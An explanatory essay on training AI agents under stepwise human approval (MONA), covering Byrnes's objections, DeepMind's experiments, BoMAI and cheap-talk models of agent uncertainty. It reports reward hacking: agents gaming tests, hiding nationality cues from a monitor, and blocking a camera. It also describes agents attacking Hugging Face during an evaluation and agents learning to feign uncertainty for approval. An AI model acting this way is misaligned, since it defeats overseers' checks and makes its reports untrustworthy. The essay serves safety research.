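In that case, Byrnes supposed that the lidar agent had unmonitored internet access while it was thinking. It breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, and uses what it learns to propose a better first step. The overseer likes the proposal and so rewards the break-in without knowing about it. Byrnes wanted the agent to propose reading the textbook as its first step, but he couldn't see why it would.

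Karnofsky replied that the overseer could make the agent produce its alternative proposals without a browser or other tools, so that an audit would not reward it for information it had stolen while preparing them. This addresses the theft but not Byrnes's other concern, because the agent will ask for the textbook only if the overseer thinks reading it is better than the alternatives. She can probably judge that for a general textbook at the start of a project, but it would be harder at step 19.57.3.2.

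In Karnofsky's procedure, the overseer also questions the agent at length about its reasoning before comparing the alternatives. That could give her some of the missing context, though the agent learns to give whichever answers score well. He claims only a modest benefit, that the scheme avoids rewarding dangerous behaviour and at worst rewards things that look better than they are. Byrnes reports that the two of them disagree about how much the scheme reduces performance. Commenters under the 2023 post discussed deception and short-sightedness but not the argument about information.

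When the MONA paper came out in 2025, Byrnes asked whether it described the same idea, and Rohin Shah, a co-author, confirmed it. Another commenter in the discussion asked whether an agent would learn to please its judges and accomplish nothing. Shah, speaking only for himself, expected that an agent booking restaurant tables would sometimes click the wrong link, go back and carry on, making it somewhat inefficient but not useless. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent that learned from outcomes.

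Shah also said that, for agents that use computers, he would probably let the overseer see an action's immediate consequence before rating it. This would help with some tests. If the overseer could open the laser standard first, she could check whether it covers the pulses the agent asked about and prefer it to nine other documents that don't. She still wouldn't know whether the agent needed this information. With the bolt supplier, the immediate consequence is a sent email, and the answer might take days to arrive.

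### Byrnes's conditions and doubts

Byrnes still holds this view. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he rules out MONA mainly because he thinks it would leave an AI too weak, and refers back to the 2023 argument. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his online introduction to AI safety that he revised in January 2026, he argues more strongly that a powerful AI with no preferences about future outcomes would do nothing of note, and that a less cautious company's AI would outcompete it.

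These conclusions depend on the kind of AI he has in mind. He expects powerful AI to learn roughly as a human brain does within one lifetime, through what he calls actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system builds a model of the world, uses it to imagine plans, and learns from rewards to judge which plans are promising. If it gets its skill mainly from rewards, and the rewards are never higher for the useful test than for the useless one, it has little other way to learn the difference.

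A language model starts out differently because it first learns to imitate a large body of human writing, which includes many sensible questions. It may keep asking such questions even if the overseer's ratings don't encourage them. Byrnes says his argument might not apply to language models. In 2023 he thought stepwise approval might not hurt the performance of the AI of the time, and might even improve it, because that AI was not yet good at figuring things out. AI agents have become much better at that since, so this reason is weaker now. In 2025 Byrnes also left open whether future language models would get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, which would bring them closer to the case he worries about.

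He also assumes that nobody can read the agent's uncertainty from its internal workings. If the overseer could, he says, she could check the agent's reports against it and reward the honest ones. That would largely solve the lidar problem, but she would still need to understand the airplane to judge the email about bolts.

When Byrnes estimates the loss in performance, he also assumes that training works as intended and the agent cares only about its next rating. But elsewhere in the post he argues that it will probably come to care about later events too, because predicting the overseer's opinion involves thinking about the future. An agent that cared about the project would have a reason to buy the document it needs, but it would also be more dangerous, since its goals would extend beyond the next audit. The more an agent wants the project to succeed, the less trouble it should have choosing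 tests and the less protection the training provides, so Byrnes's two objections can't both apply in full to the same agent.

He presents all this as tentative. He adds "I think" in brackets to the headings on missing context, information and Move 37, and near the end he worries that his complaints about lost performance have good answers that he did not try hard enough to find.

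## The case that overseers can judge tests they would not have proposed

Byrnes suspected that his complaints about lost performance had good answers, and Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer some. Their main concern is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. An agent that learns from results can find hacks that take several steps, each of which looks harmless. MONA removes the incentive to learn these, but the agent will also miss excellent plans that nobody can understand. The researchers think this loss can be acceptable, partly because an overseer can often recognise a good plan that she would never have thought of. If so, she should be able to recognise many good tests too.

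### What each method maximises

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a, in situation s, that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of γ^k × (reward k steps later), over all the remaining steps

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the step itself, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximise

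r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term, r_I, is again the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is the overseer's approval, which is her forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

For a test, the immediate reward is usually just the cost. Suppose the $225 laser standard saves an average of $5,000 in redesign if the agent doesn't know the legal limit, and nothing if it does. Over enough projects, ordinary training would score the purchase at +$4,775 when the agent doesn't know the limit and −$225 when it does. Under MONA, the score is −$225 plus the savings the overseer forecasts. If she thinks the agent is as likely to know the limit as not, she forecasts $2,500, and the purchase scores +$2,275 in both cases.

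A perfect forecast of future reward would solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent could expect after the action, then MONA produces an agent that is itself the best possible. They also prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert could expect by taking over after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert.

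Both proofs treat the situation s as known. The usual way to cover an uncertain agent is to count its beliefs as part of the situation. The overseer can then forecast perfectly only if she knows those beliefs, and in the lidar case she does not.

According to the paper, ordinary training gives the agent a reason to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it a reason to influence only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. So an agent trained with MONA has no reason to set up a hack for later, but it does have a reason to make the overseer think its action will turn out well.

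### Six ways to construct the approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They don't discuss how each would evaluate a test, but this can be worked out from their descriptions.

In the most cautious version, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves the action if it would help her do so. She can see value in a test that would settle her own doubts. But in the earlier example, where she gives the new design a 10% chance of working, she sees no value in an 80% accurate test because no result would change her choice. The researchers consider this version too conservative because she can't approve any part of a plan unless she could complete all of it.

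They expect that a more permissive version will often be right. In this version, the overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next, so she can allow for the agent knowing more than she does. If she averages the 80% test's value over the beliefs the agent might hold, the result is no longer zero. This can keep her from refusing the test, but the test may still not be chosen, because she gives it the same score whichever belief the agent holds.

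She could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market or a team of researchers. Traders who had watched many similar agents might notice that these agents rarely need the documents they ask for, and value the purchases less. But the traders may also predict a high reward without caring how the agent gets it, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack.

A fourth approach replaces the prediction with a trial. After the agent acts, the overseer finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and the reward she gets becomes the approval. This measures only how much a test helps the overseer herself. If she already knows the legal limit for the laser, buying the standard won't improve her design, so the purchase scores badly even when the agent needs it.

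If the agent finishes the task in the simulator instead, its private uncertainty affects the score. An agent that already knows the limit will produce equally lawful designs with or without the purchase, while one that doesn't will do better with it, so nobody has to ask the agent what it knows. But the simulator has to contain the answer. It is easy to include a copy of the laser standard, but not the result of an experiment that nobody has run. With a perfect simulator, the agent's incentives would also be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, so this approach gives up most of MONA's safety benefit.

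The last option is to run the whole task for real and calculate approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives full credit for useful tests but doesn't protect against hacks.

The methods that measure a test's value to this particular agent therefore also let results back into training. An overseer who wants the protection of keeping results out of training has to predict that value instead of measuring it.

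As a compromise, training can count the immediate rewards of the next few steps and use approval only for what comes after them. The score for buying the laser standard would then depend partly on what the agent does after reading it. In general, a longer horizon makes the agent more capable but leaves more room for hacks that take several steps.

Another option is to make each step larger. David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, discussed this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. The overseer might let an agent work for an hour and rate whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the final result. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

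A programming agent can run many quick tests in an hour and use their results, so the overseer can rate the hour's work as a whole without valuing each test. Shah suggests showing the overseer an action's immediate consequence, which helps in the same way over a shorter period. Neither approach helps much with a month-long experiment, unless a month of unsupervised work would also be safe.

### Judging is easier than inventing

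The second of the six constructions, which the researchers favour, relies on their claim that people find it easier to evaluate plans than to generate and carry them out. Lindner, for example, told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to devise, and that he often reads one he would not have come up with himself and thinks someone should definitely do it. He infers that his feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does, and that feedback from better researchers could take it further.

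His experience is good evidence that an overseer can appreciate a test she wouldn't have proposed. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty that only the agent has, because research proposals are usually about questions nobody can answer yet, so the reader shares the writer's uncertainty. The student has also thrown out the weaker ideas before Lindner sees them, which Byrnes's indifferent agent would have no reason to do. Lindner is also describing his impressions of proposals before anyone has done the work, and those impressions may be wrong.

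The interview also suggests a reply to Byrnes's demand that the overseer be able to pick one useful email out of a million. Lindner expects good strategies to score somewhat higher than bad ones even when the ratings are noisy, and training averages over many ratings. Suppose useful questions average 7.2 out of 10 and useless ones 7.0, with individual scores typically varying by 2 points. About 800 ratings of each kind would distinguish the averages with reasonable confidence. An AI model could easily supply that many ratings, but collecting them would be difficult if each one took an expert an afternoon.

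This works only if the averages differ. They might differ for the bolt email, if an overseer who studies the airplane is slightly more likely to see that the tempering temperature matters. For the laser standard, an agent that knows the limit can write the same request as one that doesn't, so more ratings of the request won't help.

Farquhar and colleagues would also let the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it. For the bolt email, an explanation could supply the missing history of the design. They acknowledge that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely, where one action earns an undeserved high rating. MONA doesn't prevent this, and they would combine it with other methods that help the overseer judge individual steps.

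She can also put far more effort into a rating than the agent put into the proposal. The paper suggests using prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects, since training can wait for a rating even if a working agent couldn't. A team could spend a week finding out whether anything in the airplane depends on how the supplier tempers its bolts. Even then, she may not learn what the agent knows.

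Approval may even work better than outcome feedback for tests whose purpose is easy to see, because an overseer can credit them immediately. Lindner told Filan that something similar happened in some of the MONA experiments, where the agent discovered good first steps more easily and, once training had reinforced them, explored more from there.

But Filan raised a problem with relying on forecasts. An overseer may correctly predict that an action will lead to a good result without seeing that the agent will use bad means to achieve it. His example is an agent that hands part of its task to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer knows the optimiser will deliver what the agent asked for, but can't tell how. The same problem could arise with a test that she approves only because she trusts the agent to make good use of the answer. Lindner agreed that this lets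 the outcome influence the approval, and said that they had no general solution.

### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed.

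After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did much better on tests the researchers had held back.

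In the second environment, the same model decided on made-up loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application, with a penalty for any hint of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

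In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a grid, usually four squares by four. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, which earned twice the reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. They calculated how well an ideal agent would do from each position, used this as the approval, and added random noise. With exact approval, the MONA agent reliably did what they wanted. With more noise, it needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

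This result shows that approval can be quite inaccurate and still useful, but random noise is a mild kind of error. It raises some scores and lowers others, whereas an overseer who scores every weak test as zero always errs in the same direction.

The researchers then tried approval based on trials in the loan environment. They passed each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train, and used the reward from its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to make its summaries more positive or negative depending on nationality, and the other copy's decisions followed the tone. Reward hacking returned even though the agent was still trained to look only one step ahead. Measuring a test's value by having the overseer finish the task herself is a similar trial, so it can also bring hacks back.

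### No agent had anything to find out

Byrnes's objection concerns agents that lack a fact and could get it by acting. None of the three environments has such an agent. In Camera Dropbox, the whole grid is visible and the rules are fixed. In the programming task, the agent has the full problem from the start. It writes tests but doesn't see their results before writing its program, so they serve as a specification rather than a source of information.

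The loan agent lacks information in the second step because it can no longer see the application, and it cannot ask for more. In some summaries, the agent with ordinary training pointed out that the applicant's credit history was missing and would be highly relevant. Farquhar and colleagues give this as an example of how the agent made a fairly good application sound bad. The agent could not have obtained a credit report, and its apparent concern about missing evidence helped to pass on the applicant's nationality. An overseer who rewards agents for admitting what they don't know might want to watch for admissions used in this way.

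The team also built an auction environment, but left it out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it should pay. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and expected MONA to prevent this. The agents sometimes tried sharing their limits, but under both methods they settled on bidding up to them, probably because of problems with the training setup. Although the agents had private information, no overseer had to judge whether gathering information was worthwhile.

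The experiments support the claim that MONA prevents hacks that take several steps, and they show that it can do so without ruining an agent's performance when the agent already has the information it needs. They don't show whether the agent would run the right tests when it lacks that information.

Filan and Lindner discussed a related point about the programming task. If the scores had depended only on whether each test was correct, a trivial test would have scored as well as a thorough one, and nothing in MONA would have favoured the thorough one. Lindner agreed, but thought the model would still have written reasonable tests because of its existing habits. He also suspected that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests without being told to.

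This is non-selection, and both things Lindner thought would prevent it could also help with information-gathering. It is harder to say whether they are enough for a $225 purchase in the middle of a long project.

### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance, and they give an example from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's purpose surprised people.

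Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought they had conceded too much. In the video of the match, Lee comes back to the board and thinks hard about the move, and doesn't treat it as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to partly understand it. Filan thought a top player in 2016 might have rated the move highly, though a strong amateur would not have. He thought some of the opening moves that Go programs have discovered were better examples. People could not see why these were good from the move alone, but often could after following the game for about ten more moves, out of about 200 in a typical game.

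He also said that the commentators did not see why Move 37 was the best move. An overseer with their opinion would approve it if she only had to allow or block moves. But if her ratings were used as training rewards, she would have to rate it above the alternatives, and it isn't clear that she would.

To measure how much performance this kind of training loses, Filan proposed training a program like AlphaGo on the approval of a good amateur, about 5-dan, and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes. An existing Go program of that strength could provide the ratings, perhaps with a little look-ahead, so the experiment would need no human raters. Lindner liked the idea and expected that, with good ratings, the trained program could play well above the level of the best humans, although it would miss some exceptional moves.

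The result would be strong evidence about whether judging is easier than inventing, but weaker evidence about whether overseers can judge tests. Both players in Go see the whole board, and the overseer has the same information as the agent. A game with hidden cards, in which a player can give up points to look at one, would be closer to the lidar case.

### Later work on the cost

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current AI systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They left it to others to compare the six kinds of approval in a realistic setting. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to include realistic demonstrations, but when the project began, language models were not good enough at long tasks for the training to work. He expected this to be much easier by the time of the interview.

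There seems to have been little testing since. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026) checked the original results for the grid environment and tried a less perfect overseer. The check used data the DeepMind team released and did not repeat the full training of the neural networks. In these data, the agent with ordinary training hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked its reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

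The approval behind that 99.9% came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath replaced that policy with two simple statistical models, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

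The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is not a reliable estimate of how much MONA reduces performance, because Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, the lack of hacking may not mean much either, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

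## The case for refusing tests that only the agent can value

Byrnes considers the loss of useful tests a serious drawback of stepwise approval, and Farquhar and colleagues look for ways to keep that loss small. Another response is that the loss is worth accepting. If a test makes sense only in light of something the agent alone knows, the overseer can't check why the agent wants it. A rule that she approves only what she can check works as intended when it stops such a test. The case for this view is that harmful actions can look like tests, and that even tests proposed in good faith can do irreversible damage.

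### Harmful actions that look like tests

Farquhar and colleagues see two possible explanations when an agent follows a strategy that nobody understands. The agent may have found something good that people have missed, or it may have reached unfamiliar circumstances in which the reward no longer measures what its designers wanted. The researchers don't assume that people can tell which explanation is right, or will even notice that they need to, so MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

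The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose an overseer receives requests for strange tests that all look alike to her, so she has to approve all or none. Most would save $5,000, but a few would do $1 million of damage. Approving them all saves money only if fewer than about 1 in 200 is harmful, and she is unlikely to know the proportion that precisely. That proportion may also rise once she starts approving, because an agent trained on her ratings has a reason to present other actions as tests.

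This argument depends on how bad the worst case is. Buying the $225 laser standard can waste $225, so the overseer risks little by approving it without understanding why the agent needs it. The email to the bolt supplier is nearly as safe if she reads it before it goes out. The argument is much stronger for a test that runs unfamiliar code or uses other people's computers.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer would judge them, rather than stealing the answers. They were partly wrong about the scoring, because they expected a check that OpenAI had not implemented. METR, which evaluates AI systems, inferred the motive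 from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its investigators had so much of this material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents' uncertainty appears to have been real. An overseer who could see exactly what they didn't know would have confirmed that they had something to learn, but she should still have refused the tests. Knowing what the agent is unsure about would be enough to decide the lidar case, but not a case where the test itself does harm.

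The incident is weaker support for refusing tests that nobody understands. An overseer needs no special insight to refuse an attack on another company, and a rule about which requests to refuse has no effect on an agent that acts without asking.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Honest tests can also do damage. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as is possible from its current situation. This standard is lenient in that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because nothing could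 do better from there.

To meet the standard, an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 1,000 times with bad results. In some computable world that fits everything the agent has seen, the next press brings the highest reward forever. The guarantee has to cover every computable world, so the agent must eventually press the button again. If that press also goes badly, the same argument applies to the next one, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues prove this for any course of action that a program could specify, in any recognisable circumstances that keep recurring.

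Suppose one of these courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. With probability 1, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses any real opportunity to do so. The researchers count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

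One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

The theorem undermines one reason an overseer might have for approving a test: that it could conceivably be enormously valuable. This is true of every test, including fatal ones. But the theorem doesn't show that she should refuse tests whose expected benefits outweigh their drawbacks. An agent that calculates expected value as Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend doesn't have to try everything.

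Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the moment never comes. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 to the agent, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the action will never give a reward at 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may be missing a better reward, but the researchers think stopping can be reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

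The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time before anything goes wrong. It matters most when an available action could do permanent harm. The researchers compare good oversight to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) had already designed an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that explores without choosing its own experiments. In their mathematical design, the agent runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints on a screen and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent seeks reward only for the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from changing the world outside.

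BoMAI has one set of hypotheses about how the world works and another about how a human mentor, a different person from the operator, chooses actions. It gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these as it learns. Before each episode, it considers what might happen if the mentor took over, how likely each possibility is, and how much each would change its beliefs. The average change, weighted by likelihood, is the expected information gain. Then:

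probability that the mentor takes over = the smaller of 1 and η × expected information gain

Suppose the designers set the constant η to 0.1 and the agent measures information in bits. Suppose also that a mentor-led episode would settle one yes-or-no question and teach the agent nothing else. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, it expects to gain one bit, and the mentor takes over with probability 10%. If the agent is already 97% sure of the answer, it expects to gain about 0.19 bits, and the probability is about 2%. When the agent expects to gain ten bits or more from an episode, it always hands over.

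When the mentor takes over, she chooses every action in the episode. Otherwise, the agent chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward under its most probable hypothesis about the world.

Under this scheme, the agent calculates its own uncertainty, and the result determines when it asks for help, so nobody else has to judge whether it is unsure. But the mentor decides how to explore. If a similar agent were working on the lidar project and didn't know the legal limit, it might hand the design work to an engineer. If she knew the limit, she would design within it, and the agent could learn by watching her. Otherwise, she might buy a copy of the standard.

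The calculation can also waste the mentor's time, because information gain differs from the value of information. Information gain includes any change in the agent's beliefs, even in beliefs that will never affect a decision.

### What BoMAI guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squared probabilities of a handover in each episode have a finite expected sum, even over infinitely many episodes. The probability of a handover therefore shrinks towards zero. The sum is finite because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each handover reduces it on average. The theorem still allows infinitely many handovers, as long as they become increasingly rare.

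They also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to earn far more, because it can draw conclusions from its observations that people miss. For example, they think it could propose groundbreaking research on cancer if the operator supplied enough data about the disease, even if the mentor was not very good at studying it.

Both proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true ones about the world and the mentor's behaviour, and that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over to satisfy the first assumption, so nobody could run it.

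The result that BoMAI eventually has no ambitions outside the room depends on further assumptions. The room must be properly sealed and the computer free from tampering. The agent's initial beliefs must penalise hypotheses that use a lot of memory during an episode, and accurate hypotheses in which outside events affect the current reward must need more memory than the true hypothesis. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) acknowledge that they have only informal arguments about what happens before the agent reaches this state.

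The 2020 paper describes a related agent, Mentee, that needs no sealed room and can plan further ahead. The researchers tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. This is a favourable case, because the mentor already knew where every trap was.

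Cohen and colleagues also explain why they have the mentor choose actions instead of blocking the agent's bad ones. They think blocking is better if she can recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, because blocking interrupts the agent less. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that she would never carry them out herself, even though she might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed them. An overseer who can approve good tests that she would never have thought of, as in Lindner's experience with research proposals, can also approve bad ones.

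### What the agent may never learn

BoMAI's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for what the mentor would do and what the agent itself does when it is in control. Suppose the mentor is the overseer who gives a new design a 10% chance of working and sees no value in an 80% accurate test. She never runs that test. As the agent learns this, it expects to learn less and less about the design by handing her control, so it stops handing over, although it may be as unsure about the design as it was at the start.

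BoMAI has little reason to run the test itself. It plans as though its most probable hypothesis were true, so it assigns no value to checking that hypothesis. It also ignores everything after the current episode, so an experiment whose result arrives later has no value to it.

Mentee considers all its hypotheses and can look further ahead, so it can value a test and run it without the mentor. This makes it more likely to discover things she would not, but it also loses her protection. Cohen and colleagues promise only that its exploration is safe if the mentor is trustworthy. They warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

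An agent of either kind may therefore never learn the result of an experiment that the mentor wouldn't run and that its own beliefs don't recommend. This protects it from jumping off a cliff to see whether it can fly. But if the mentor and the agent both wrongly believe a drug is useless, they may never find out that it works.

### Refusing a test can also be dangerous

Refusing tests can also cause harm, because some of the tests an overseer refuses will be safety checks. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur might want to inspect the bridge, and without an inspection he may drive across and fall.

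Suppose that in one project out of 100, the agent notices something that makes it think there is a 10% chance of a hidden defect. The other 99 have no defect, so an overseer who can't see the evidence puts the chance at 0.1%. A defect would cost $1 million if it reached customers, and a perfect test costs $2,000. If the engineers can fix the defect for free once they know about it, the test is worth $100,000 to an agent that has seen the evidence but only $1,000 to the overseer, so she refuses it.

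If the agent asks only when it has this evidence, each refusal loses $98,000 on average. The earlier calculation about strange tests that all look alike assumed that a useful test saves $5,000. If it saves $98,000 instead, approving all of them is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 1 in 11 does $1 million of damage, compared with 1 in 200 before.

A defender of refusal can answer that most safety checks have an obvious purpose. An overseer can approve a crash test for a new car without knowing the agent's private reasons for wanting it. The rule stops only checks prompted by something the agent alone has noticed, and in those cases the overseer can hold back the product as well as the test. For example, if Hugh won't let Arthur inspect the bridge, he should also stop Arthur from driving across it.

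Refusing the test is cautious only if the overseer also stops whatever the test was supposed to make safe. That could be a serious drawback, because an agent could then halt a project just by expressing a doubt.

She could instead run the test herself or give it to someone she trusts. The agent then couldn't use the test to hide something harmful, and the defect would still be found. But she would be paying $2,000 for a test that is worth $1,000 given her own beliefs, so she would still need a reason to take the agent's doubt seriously.

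## Whether an agent can make its uncertainty credible

The overseer who refused the $2,000 safety check would have approved it if she had believed the agent had seen signs of a defect. But an agent can claim to have seen signs when it hasn't. If she approves tests whenever the agent says "I do not know this, and it matters", training on her approval makes the agent more likely to say it, whether or not it is true.

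The lidar project shows how such a statement can lose its meaning. The overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent knows the legal limit. If the agent doesn't know it, buying the $225 standard saves an average of $5,000. Suppose the agent at first says it is unsure only when it is. The overseer learns to trust this, so she scores a purchase at +$4,775 when the agent says it is unsure and at −$225 when it doesn't. An agent that knows the limit can then earn the higher score by saying it is unsure, and training pushes it to do so. Once the agent says this every time, the overseer learns nothing from the statement and goes back to scoring every purchase at +$2,275.

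The overseer can at least check whether the answer matters. Before the agent emails the bolt supplier, she can ask what it would do after each possible reply. If the design would be the same at any tempering temperature, the email is pointless. If the agent says that a high temperature would call for thicker bolts, an engineer can check that claim. It is harder to check that the agent doesn't already know the answer, because an agent that knows the legal limit, for example, can still say that it doesn't.

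### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. How much she can learn from the message depends on how closely their interests agree.

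Their main example can be restated as a testing budget. The agent knows how much testing a project needs, while the overseer knows only that the need is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. She wants to spend exactly what the project needs, but the agent always wants to spend $100 more. She can't rely on exact figures from the agent because it would inflate them, but she can believe it if it tells her only whether the need is above or below $300. She would then spend $650 or $150, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the need is exactly $300, the agent wants $400, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers $150 when the need is lower and $650 when the need is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent wanted to spend at least $250 more than she did, she could learn nothing from what it told her.

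An agent trained only on approval is a more extreme case. Its training rewards a high rating whether or not it knows the limit, so it sends the same message in both situations. Taking a point off the rating for each request doesn't help, because the penalty is the same whether or not the agent knows the limit, and so it discourages requests in both situations or in neither.

Charging for tests can make an agent's uncertainty credible if the agent gains more from a test when it needs the answer. This is true of an agent that learned from outcomes, as long as its reward included the price of tests. Buying a document it didn't need would have cost it $225. Its requests can be credible when approval only allows or blocks the test.

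An agent's comparisons between options are also easier to believe than its requests for more information. Suppose the overseer will buy one of ten documents in any case and asks the agent which it needs most. If she gives the same rating whichever document it names, the agent gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, so its answer depends on habits it learned elsewhere.

### Why Tong's robot does not ask

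Communication can fail even between partners who want the same thing. In Tong's warehouse, the robot and its operator share one reward, but the robot doesn't warn her about the broken shelf bracket, because asking would reduce that reward by 100 and she would let the grab go ahead anyway. The grab gains 430 if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it isn't, so she would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34%. She puts it at 30%.

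Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab. The robot still has to decide whether asking is worthwhile, because it doesn't know how much she minds a fallen stack. In Tong's example, it thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop. When there is a hazard, asking gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Hazards are present 30% of the time, so the rule gains an average of 96 per proposed grab.

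Her original 30% no longer affects whether the robot should ask, because the request replaces it. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%.

This works only if the robot stays silent when the shelf is sound. If it asked every time, her estimate would stay at 30%, the grab would go ahead, and the team would waste 100. Tong's robot has no reason to ask every time, because it would share the loss. An agent trained on ratings may have one, but Tong's model does not cover that case.

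Tong's model builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In that game, the human has the missing information, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants its action. If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her, then on average acting immediately is worth 0 and waiting for her permission is worth 5, because she stops the bad actions. The robot gains less from waiting if she makes mistakes, and the researchers say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a toddler an off switch. In Tong's game, the robot has the missing information, so the operator's judgement helps only if she learns from the request.

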